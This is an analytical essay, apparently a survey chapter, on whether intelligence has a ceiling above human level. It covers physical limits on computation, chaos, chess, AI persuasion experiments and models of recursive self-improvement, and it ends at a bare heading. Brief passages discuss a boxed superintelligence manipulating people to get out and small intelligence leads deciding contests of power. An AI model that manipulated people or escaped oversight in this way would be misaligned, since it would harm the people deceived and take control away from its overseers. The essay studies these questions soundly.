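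In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit, $mc^2/h$, where $h = 2\pi\hbar$. This is $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's own figure relies on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin.

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A region of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most

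$$I \leq \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2} \text{ bits.}$$

The Bekenstein bound for a kilogram in a one-litre ball is about $10^{42}$ bits. Lloyd's estimate for a litre-sized computer is much lower, about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits, because he counts the states that hot radiation in that volume can take. Only a black hole reaches the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold just $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits.

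The speed of light limits how well the parts of a computer can work together. In Lloyd's litre-sized computer, each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time a signal took to cross the machine. In a computer as big as the Earth, a signal would take 43 milliseconds to cross. A larger computer can do more work in total, but it behaves more and more like a collection of separate machines.

Lloyd calls his one-kilogram computer the "ultimate laptop" and does not claim that anyone could build it. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error per ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the speed limit further, by three orders of magnitude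 for parallel computing and nine for serial computing.

A less extreme version uses ordinary matter. One kilogram contains about $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped $10^{15}$ times per second, the computer would perform $10^{40}$ operations per second. That is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop but $10^{23}$ times the highest estimate for the brain. Getting data in and out would also be a problem. Lloyd considers a smaller machine with $10^{23}$ bits, whose memory would take thousands of years to read once at a trillion bits per second.

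### How long Moore's law could last

Physicists often use "Moore's law" to mean any steady doubling of computing power, not just of transistor counts. Lloyd, in a passage quoted in *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017), calculated how long this doubling could continue. Computers of the time were about forty orders of magnitude short of the ultimate laptop. If their power doubled every two years, they would reach it in about 250 years, but Lloyd called this extrapolation highly unlikely.

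In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate how much computing a civilisation could ever do if it used everything it could reach. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede faster than light and stay out of reach forever. Krauss and Starkman imagine self-replicating machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. At most about $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules could ever arrive. The accelerating expansion also sets a minimum temperature, and cooling a computer below it takes extra energy. Dividing the energy by $k_B T \ln 2$ at that temperature gives at most $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits processed in the whole future of the universe.

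They conclude from this that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. Going from a single bit to $10^{120}$ bits takes about 399 doublings, which at 18 months each is just under 600 years. Vinding reports that Krauss later gave a figure below 400 years for our own civilisation, partly because computing power has already been doubling for more than a century. The result assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If it grew denser over time, the limit would be much tighter.

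The table compares these ceilings. The two rows on power come from Forethought, which supposes that AI chips could take a share of electricity 100 times larger than today's and that solar power on Earth could capture 3,000 times as much energy as the current economy uses.

| Ceiling | What grows | Room left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon chips (Ho and colleagues) | Operations per joule | 200 times | 7.6 |
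| Landauer limit at room temperature (Forethought) | Operations per joule | 3 million times | 21.5 |
| Solar power on Earth (Forethought) | Power for AI chips | 300,000 times | 18 |
| The Sun's whole output (Forethought) | Power for AI chips | $3 \times 10^{14}$ times | 48 |
| One kilogram of matter (Lloyd) | Operations per second | $10^{40}$ times | 133 |
| The reachable universe (Krauss and Starkman) | Total bits processed, counted from one | $10^{120}$ times | 399 |

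A civilisation could have both more energy and better chips, so the rows on power and efficiency can be combined. Chips at the Landauer limit, running on all the solar power that Forethought thinks the Earth could supply, would give about 40 doublings of computing power. This figure doesn't show how much more intelligent a system with that much computing power would be. Forethought thinks better software could add around 12 orders of magnitude, or roughly another 40 doublings, but it bases this on a loose comparison with human learning.

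### Kurzweil's reply to the "criticism from Malthus"

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would outrun the food supply. Kurzweil uses Malthus's name for the objection that exponential trends always run out of resources. The standard example is rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until the land couldn't support any more.

When an interviewer raised this in Partisan Review (2000), Kurzweil answered that technological evolution draws on two resources: the order it has already built up and the chaos in its surroundings, which supplies new options. It is hard to see how anyone could measure either resource or tell when it was running out.

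Kurzweil gives a much better answer in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Alan reprints the relevant chapter in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. In it, Kurzweil accepts that the growth of computing has a limit, but concludes that computation needs so little matter and energy that the limit lies far above the brain: "So yes, there are limits, but they're not very limiting." He calculates that one kilogram of ordinary matter, using reversible logic and storing about 100 bits per atom, could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, which he puts at about $10^{16}$ times the power of all human brains together. He also calculates that 0.03% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would meet the world's projected energy needs in 2030.

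This answers the Malthusian objection. The rabbits ran out of something they needed in large amounts, but computing needs very little matter or energy per operation. Even if each atom stored one bit instead of 100 and the brain were ten times as powerful as Kurzweil assumes, his one-kilogram computer would still outperform all human brains combined by a factor of $10^{13}$.

Growth can stop for other reasons long before it reaches a physical limit, so a distant limit doesn't show that the trends will continue. Kurzweil infers too much when he says we can confidently expect them to continue for at least another century because the minimum matter and energy per bit are so small. Airliners cruise at about a millionth of the speed of light, so physics allows them around 20 more doublings of speed, about as many doublings as Rubin has left before it reaches the Landauer limit. Yet airliners haven't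 become faster since the 1960s, because flying faster uses too much fuel and makes too much noise.

Lloyd made the same point about the limits he calculated, warning that even ingenious designers might never reach them. He also noted an encouraging exception, which is that small quantum computers already flip individual bits as fast as their energy allows, but nobody knows how to do this with a kilogram of matter at once. *The Singularity Is Far* argues that human stupidity and greed could stop progress long before it meets fundamental physical limits, whereas Kurzweil expects it to continue almost undisturbed until then. Vinding expects engineering and economic constraints to end Moore's law well before the physical limits do.

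Time is also a constraint. Ord points to the generation time, which is how long an AI system needs to produce its improved successor. Changing the software around a model might take seconds and designing a better training run might take months, but developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI could shorten these times, though Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can shrink to almost nothing. If each generation improved on the last by a constant proportion and the generation time had a minimum, growth would eventually become exponential, and possibly very fast, until it approached one of the ceilings on his list.

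## How much room there is above human ability

Physics allows computers far more powerful than a brain, but the extra power is useless on a task that people already do about as well as anything could. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task that leave little room above human ability. Some are so easy that people do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, and others are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly, like forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. Most of science, engineering and politics is somewhere in between, and the dispute is about how much better than people anything could be at those.

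### Why the human level looks arbitrary

A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and grow from parts that evolved hundreds of millions of years ago. A data centre has none of these constraints. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasise these differences in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they claim that machines could get near the physical limits wherever brains fall short of them.

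Yudkowsky and Soares use speed as their worked example. A transistor can switch billions of times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a computer needed a thousand switching steps in sequence to do the work of one nerve impulse, at a billion switches per second it could get through a million impulses in a row every second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron. This is an estimate of how fast human-style thinking could run on today's hardware with the right program. It isn't a prediction about simulating a brain, and it leaves out the work a neuron does to determine whether it fires. It also doesn't show whether better thinking is possible.

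*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of advantages that grow with computing power. The team is mostly at Google DeepMind and includes Hutter and Legg. Machines can read, write and think faster than people and hold more in memory. They can also move to better hardware, share what they learn directly and make exact copies of themselves. A company can copy a trained program as often as it likes, instead of having to find another one, as a hospital must when it wants a second surgeon with twenty years of experience.

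Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". The qualification matters because most of the advantages they list concern speed, memory and cooperation. These are better evidence that AIs could form a very capable workforce than that a single AI could think more deeply than any person.

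The evidence about depth is thinner. Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. He sees "no good arguments" for placing humans near the top even of possible biological intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a technological civilisation, because they started building one about as soon as they were able to. Neither argument is conclusive. On the other side, Hutter notes that behaviour once called irrational often turns out to make sense given what the person wanted, so we may be better at achieving our goals than we look.

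### The limits of a brain made of neurons

Brains seem to be near some physical limits. "The Limits of Intelligence", a 2011 *Scientific American* article, explains why evolution would struggle to make ours much better.

A bigger brain needs more energy. The human brain is 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. In a bigger brain, signals also have further to travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%.

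Smaller neurons would save space and energy, but they would be too noisy. Neurons fire by opening tiny protein valves, and heat sometimes opens one by accident. A thick axon has so many valves that a few accidental openings make little difference. The brain's thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Simon Laughlin, the neuroscientist behind these calculations, concludes that the cortex works close to the physical limit for axons, but he doubts that brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

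Very little of this applies to machines. Chips also have a noise problem, and according to the article, a single stray boron atom could make a transistor unreliable once transistors shrank to about 10 nanometres. But engineers can switch to a different design, whereas evolution has to modify existing parts. Computers also aren't limited to the energy in the food one animal can find in a day. The wiring problem does apply to machines, because signals take longer to cross a larger one. On the whole, the biological limits are evidence against a general ceiling near human level, because the more they explain why people aren't smarter, the less reason there is to think that intelligence itself has a limit there.

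One finding in the article might suggest that there is less room for improvement. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that their circuits for vision, smell and memory all have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, there may be little left to improve. However, evolution has only selected among circuits made of neurons, so AI researchers might still gain by looking for a different arrangement for machines. Airliners, for example, fly without the flapping wings that birds, bats and insects all use.

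### Kelly's case for a ceiling close to us

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the same comparison with flight to argue that AI will think differently from us rather than better. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he rejects the idea that intelligence can expand without limit, which he sees as a core belief of people who expect superintelligence. He writes that temperature, space and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is presumably finite too, and he asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at that limit.

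Kelly is right that nobody has shown intelligence to be unlimited, but his examples don't suggest that people are near the limit. Speed is finite, yet the fastest sprinter runs at roughly a thirty-millionth of the speed of light. Kelly himself gives some evidence that we aren't at the maximum when he says that calculators and search engines already exceed us at arithmetic and memory.

He has a better argument about trade-offs. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He compares this with physical work. As a group, machines can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything the human body can do. He therefore expects many kinds of artificial mind, each ahead of us in only some ways.

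But a trade-off limits what a designer can do with a fixed budget. A modern phone takes worse photos than a professional camera and plays music less well than a good stereo. It still does most of its jobs better than the pocket devices of the 1990s did, because all its parts have improved. An AI system with far more computing power than a brain could likewise beat people in every field while losing to a specialised program in each. It could also use those programs, as people use calculators. Kelly's comparison with industrial machines does give a reason to expect a long gap between the first machine to beat people at any one thing and the first to beat them at nearly everything.

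### Chaos

Even if machines become far more intelligent than people, they might not achieve far more, because more intelligence doesn't help with some problems. Heninger and Johnson take their main example from chaos theory, which describes systems where small errors grow exponentially.

Say that a forecaster measures the present state of the weather with a small error $e_0$, and that errors double every $d$ days. After $t$ days the error is $e_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $E$, it lasts for

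$$T = d \log_2\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right) \text{ days.}$$

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides $e_0$ by 1,000, which adds $d \log_2(1{,}000)$, or about $10d$, days of useful forecast. If errors double daily, that is about ten more days, and instruments a million times more precise would add only about twenty. Instruments also can't keep improving forever, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

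Heninger (2023) works through the same problem for pinball. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows roughly fivefold, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by about four bounces.

Some features of chaotic systems can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed, though in some chaotic systems even the long-run averages change unpredictably.

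AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. It applies this to stories in which a superintelligent AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, setting off a chain of events that no human could have foreseen. To plan this, the AI would have to predict that chain of events, and chaos rules out that type of forecast.

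The critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what follows from it. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's post, one commenter objected that the post confuses the claim that a superintelligence wouldn't know everything with the claim that it wouldn't be much better than us. The commenter thought a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. In the thread on pinball, another commenter wrote that skill usually means avoiding situations where only a genius could succeed.

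*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos prevented planning, people couldn't plan either. To argue for a ceiling near human level, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the progress everyone expects from human science. The post also points out that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically when left alone, but shaking it fast enough holds it upright.

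The critics have the stronger argument. Chaos severely limits certain forecasts, but how much that limits achievement depends on how often a goal can't be reached without them. A shipping company, for example, can build ships that survive next winter's storms without being able to forecast them.

### Hard computations and slow experiments

Some problems are fully specified but still out of reach because the search takes too long. The simplest example is guessing the key of a cipher, where each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that is a thousand times faster can therefore search keys only ten bits longer, just as a thousandfold better measurement extends a forecast by only ten doublings of its error. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values. Even if an ordinary computer at room temperature erased only one bit per guess, using the least energy possible (the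 Landauer limit), trying them all would take more energy than a trillion Suns give off in their lifetimes.

This limits brute force more than it limits intelligence. A clever attacker looks for a flaw in the cipher or steals the key. A delivery company that can't find the shortest possible route through 10,000 towns can find one that is only a few per cent longer. Mathematicians also haven't proved that most of these problems are as hard as they look. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture, the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, whatever method is used. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of it. These may be wrong, and even a correct one wouldn't necessarily make the puzzles easy.

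Experiments are a more serious obstacle in practice. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking hard, because the literature doesn't contain the answer. The experiments take months or years, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster. Simulations help, but they are faster than reality only because they leave things out, and someone has to check them against the real process at its normal speed.

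Kelly goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would know nothing new without a particle collider. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein explained the shift with general relativity, without any new measurement of Mercury. But the theory also predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, and physicists couldn't test that prediction until the eclipse of 1919.

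Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for experimental results. Instant thinking would cut this to six years. If better thinking also made half the experiments unnecessary, it would take three. Intelligence could therefore speed up the work severalfold, but not a millionfold unless researchers found a way to avoid the remaining experiments.

### What chess shows

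Chess was among the first demanding intellectual tasks in which machines clearly passed people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, while the best programs are now rated around 3,600. The comparison is rough, because programs get their ratings by playing each other. If the ratings were directly comparable, the gap of about 700 points would mean that a top program would score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. The gap between Carlsen and a strong club player is about the same size.

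People had studied chess for centuries and competed at it for a living, but they still weren't close to the best possible play. So we can't assume that long practice and strong incentives have brought people close to the limit in other fields.

Among the best chess programs, though, there does seem to be a ceiling. In 2018 DeepMind reported a match of 1,000 games between its program AlphaZero and Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, which is 57% of the points. Draws between top programs are so common that organisers of engine tournaments now often choose lopsided openings to get decisive games. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, no program, however intelligent, can beat an opponent that never makes a losing mistake. At least when measured by results, then, there is much less room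 above the best machines than there was above the best humans.

This doesn't transfer easily to general ability. A chess program has the exact rules and the full position, and it can play against itself millions of times with a clear result after every game. A government can't try out millions of versions of its foreign policy to see which works best. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI has relied on training with answers that a computer can check. Where no such check exists, he thinks performance may plateau even with unlimited computing power.

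### What the persuasion experiments show

Persuasion is a less tidy test because it has no fixed rules and the other person can disagree. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

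The researchers gave the human experts plenty of help. The debaters, all semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, before they came back for a second round.

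| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best online workers from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | | about 13 points |

No individual outperformed the AI systems in the first two experiments. The best person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased them by less than 7 pence.

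The most informative result about headroom is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

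In these experiments, the AI was more persuasive than the best human persuaders because it said more. Its individual replies were no more convincing than an expert's. This fits the view that machines will surpass us first through speed and memory, and it leaves open whether anyone could write much better arguments than a champion debater. It also weakens the idea that unpredictable brains protect people from manipulation, since the AI didn't need to predict anyone's exact thoughts. Making more claims changed more minds on average.

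When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers. A friend or a doctor talking face to face might be more persuasive than either the AI or the human persuaders, and a system that persuades people well may still be poor at designing an experiment or running a company.

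### When a small lead is enough

Even if the ceiling were only slightly above human level, the difference might still matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that small advantages have often been decisive, citing the Spanish conquistadors. Hutter makes a similar point about competition between near-perfect agents.

A small advantage can become decisive when it is repeated many times. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each independent round has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 rounds. A trading firm that makes thousands of similar bets can make a lot of money from an advantage this small. A small advantage can also decide an election, because the winner takes office however narrow the margin. A campaign with a lasting advantage of 1.5 points per conversation, about what the AI systems had over human persuaders after several months, could win a close race if it reached enough voters.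 But Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive each message is.

In other contests a small lead makes little difference. AlphaZero was the better player but still drew 84% of its games, because the weaker side in chess can often force a draw. The conquistadors are also a doubtful example. They had steel, horses and many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the conquistadors' brains were no different from those of the people they conquered, so the conquest is evidence of how much a lead in technology can matter, rather than a small lead in intelligence. People facing a slightly smarter machine might also have machines of their own.

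Even if AI could never exceed the best human experts in any field, it could still surpass every individual person, because nobody is an expert in everything. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matched experts across a broad range of tasks, without beating them at any, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. For example, it could check a bridge design against the geology, the building code and the budget without consulting separate specialists.

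## Whether each further gain gets harder

AI progress could become very slow long before it reaches any limit, even if that limit is far above human ability. A new runner may take two minutes off her mile time in her first year of training and only two seconds in her second. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort yields less improvement than the one before. AI research differs from running because a more capable AI system can do more of the work of building its successor. The pace of progress then depends on whether the work gets harder faster than the researchers get better at it.

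### Chalmers's argument that each generation builds a better one

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers worked out which assumptions this takes. His argument has three steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
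3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which he defines as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Soon after" means within decades. Chalmers allows that a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop the sequence. The third step relies on Good's loop of machines designing better machines.

The loop only gets far if each improvement adds enough to the ability to make the next one. Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

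Chalmers himself describes how the premise might fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, these gains (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on) never take the system more than about 21% above its starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on, growth has no limit, but intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double. Diminishing returns can therefore create a ceiling of their own or merely make progress very slow. The first two gains are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which will happen.

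Chalmers defends the thesis by suggesting that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to so many breakthroughs that the next gain would exceed 10%. He cites Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. Chalmers adds that even if returns do diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

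Most of the argument depends on this premise, but it got little attention at first. A journal later published responses from 27 authors to the paper, and Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the premise.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad did focus on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He replies that the Turing example is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains stay large through many rounds of self-improvement. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was, Thorstad says, but much less able to design intelligent systems. And if Turing could design a computer when almost nobody else could, the gap in design ability may not have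 been small.

Thorstad is right about the example, which covers only one turn of the loop because Turing's computers didn't go on to design better computers. A weak argument for the thesis doesn't make the thesis false, but Thorstad also gives five reasons to expect growth to slow.

In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which is fair, but weaker claims need less. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for an intelligence explosion, but it would still be fast enough for most forecasts of superintelligence.

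His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish go first, leaving deeper and more cautious ones. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Stricter safety rules may explain some of the decline in drugs, but Thorstad finds the same pattern in computing. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put about eighteen times as much research effort into it.

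AI systems that do research would avoid part of this problem. Human scientists have to spend more and more years learning what others have discovered, and Thorstad accepts that machines are much better at storing large amounts of knowledge. But he says the main difficulty is that fewer discoveries are left to make, which even a better researcher would face.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours and AI reduces nine of them to almost nothing. The research still takes an hour, so it goes only ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. The step that AI doesn't shorten could be building a chip factory or a power station. This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion over a weekend, but a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous.

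His fourth reason is physical constraints, by which he mostly means those already slowing Moore's law, such as overheating and the cost of new factories.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

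The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because linear progress in Elo ratings is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Weather is a better example for Thorstad, because people care about how many days ahead they can forecast, and chaos means that each extra day requires multiplying the precision. His evidence makes it doubtful that a thousand times more computing power would make an AI researcher a thousand times better. But it doesn't show that progress will stop, because performance in all five areas kept improving as long as computing power kept growing.

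### Whether a smarter system is a better designer

The AI researcher Toby Walsh had already distinguished intelligence from the ability to improve it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He considers one of the strongest arguments against it to be that people confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve that intelligence (quoted in Yampolskiy's 2017 reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*). AlphaZero, for example, plays chess better than any human but can't write a chess program.

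Walsh also notes that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass a certain level, as in the series of gains that stops at 21%. Yampolskiy similarly writes in *The Singularity May Be Near* that diminishing returns quickly set in once researchers have found the easy improvements.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists several replies to Walsh, including Bostrom's point that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. Speed could make up for a lack of talent if the work is mostly thinking, but it would help much less if each idea needed a month-long experiment.

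Chalmers's paper already contains a better reply. He shows that his argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence, only some ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and he suggests programming. A system that programs better than people might write another that programs better still, even if it plays chess badly. So Walsh's distinction rules out an easy inference from "very intelligent" to "good at improving AI", but it doesn't rule out a loop in which each system uses its design ability to build a better designer.

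This reply may make the result much less interesting, because better programming might not bring better science, diplomacy or medical advice. Chalmers calls this an open question, but he suspects that enough other abilities would improve too, if only because excellent programmers could build separate systems for other jobs.

### How doubling times change

The growth equation $\dot{A} = kA^r$ puts the dispute into numbers. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology. The power $r$ then determines how the speed of research depends on the level already reached. For any $r$ other than 1, the time it takes to get from $A$ to $2A$ is

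$$T = \frac{2^{1-r} - 1}{k(1 - r)}\, A^{1-r}$$

The next doubling starts from $2A$ instead of $A$, so it takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long. At $r = 0.5$, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. At $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time. At $r = 1.5$, each takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of $1/(1 - 0.71)$, or about 3.4, times as long as the first.

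If the first doubling takes a year, the three cases look like this:

| | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.41 years | 1 year | 0.71 years |
| Tenth doubling | 22.6 years | 1 year | 16 days |
| First ten doublings together | 75 years | 10 years | 3.31 years |
| First twenty doublings together | 2,470 years | 20 years | 3.41 years |

Growth at $r = 0.5$ has no ceiling, but a thousandfold increase takes a human lifetime and a millionfold increase takes more than two thousand years. The lack of a ceiling would hardly matter to anyone alive today.

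The results are also very sensitive to $r$ near $r = 1$. The first ten doublings take about 14 years at $r = 0.9$ and 7.5 years at $r = 1.1$. The difference later is much larger, because growth keeps slowing forever at $r = 0.9$, while at $r = 1.1$ the formula reaches infinity before year 15.

### Diminishing returns with a growing number of researchers

Thorstad's fishing argument seems to show that $r$ must be below 1. Whether it does depends on how many people are fishing. Ord explains this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

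$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is how productive each one is. The power $\lambda$ is at most 1. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much, because some duplicate each other's work. The power $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If $\beta$ is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, then $r = 1 - \beta$, which is below 1, and growth slows as Thorstad expects.

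But AI systems can be researchers too. In the model of a "labour explosion" by Davidson and colleagues, $A$ measures how efficiently AI researchers use computing power. When $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With $C$ for the amount of computing power, the number of researchers is $L = CA$, and the equation becomes

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1 + \lambda - \beta}$$

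If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth accelerates whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.4$. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, and together they do $2^{0.7}$, or 1.62, times as much research. But each further percentage gain now takes $2^{0.4}$, or 1.32, times as much research. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.62/1.32, or 1.23, and the next doubling takes only 0.81 times as long. With a fixed staff of humans, ideas would get harder to find at the same rate, but the next doubling would take 1.32 times as long.

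So Thorstad needs to show that research gets harder faster than the extra AI researchers can make up for, not just that it gets harder. He acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms, one by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho and the other by Daniel Eth and Davidson. According to the paper, both found that better technology alone doesn't make growth accelerate. Any acceleration has to come from further feedback, such as AI systems that take part in the research.

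Bloom's figures for Moore's law even count against the conclusion that Thorstad draws from them. In Jones's equation, if technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort must equal $\beta$ times the growth rate of technology. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about 4 doublings. On these figures, $\lambda$ is about five times $\beta$. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers at no extra cost, progress would have accelerated, even though research productivity was falling the whole time.

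This calculation leaves a lot out. Researchers can't make chips without factories, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of factories. Much of the growth in research effort was spending on equipment rather than people, and adding AI researchers wouldn't automatically add equipment. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is therefore stronger than his argument about ideas.

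### Ord's correction for the length of the loop

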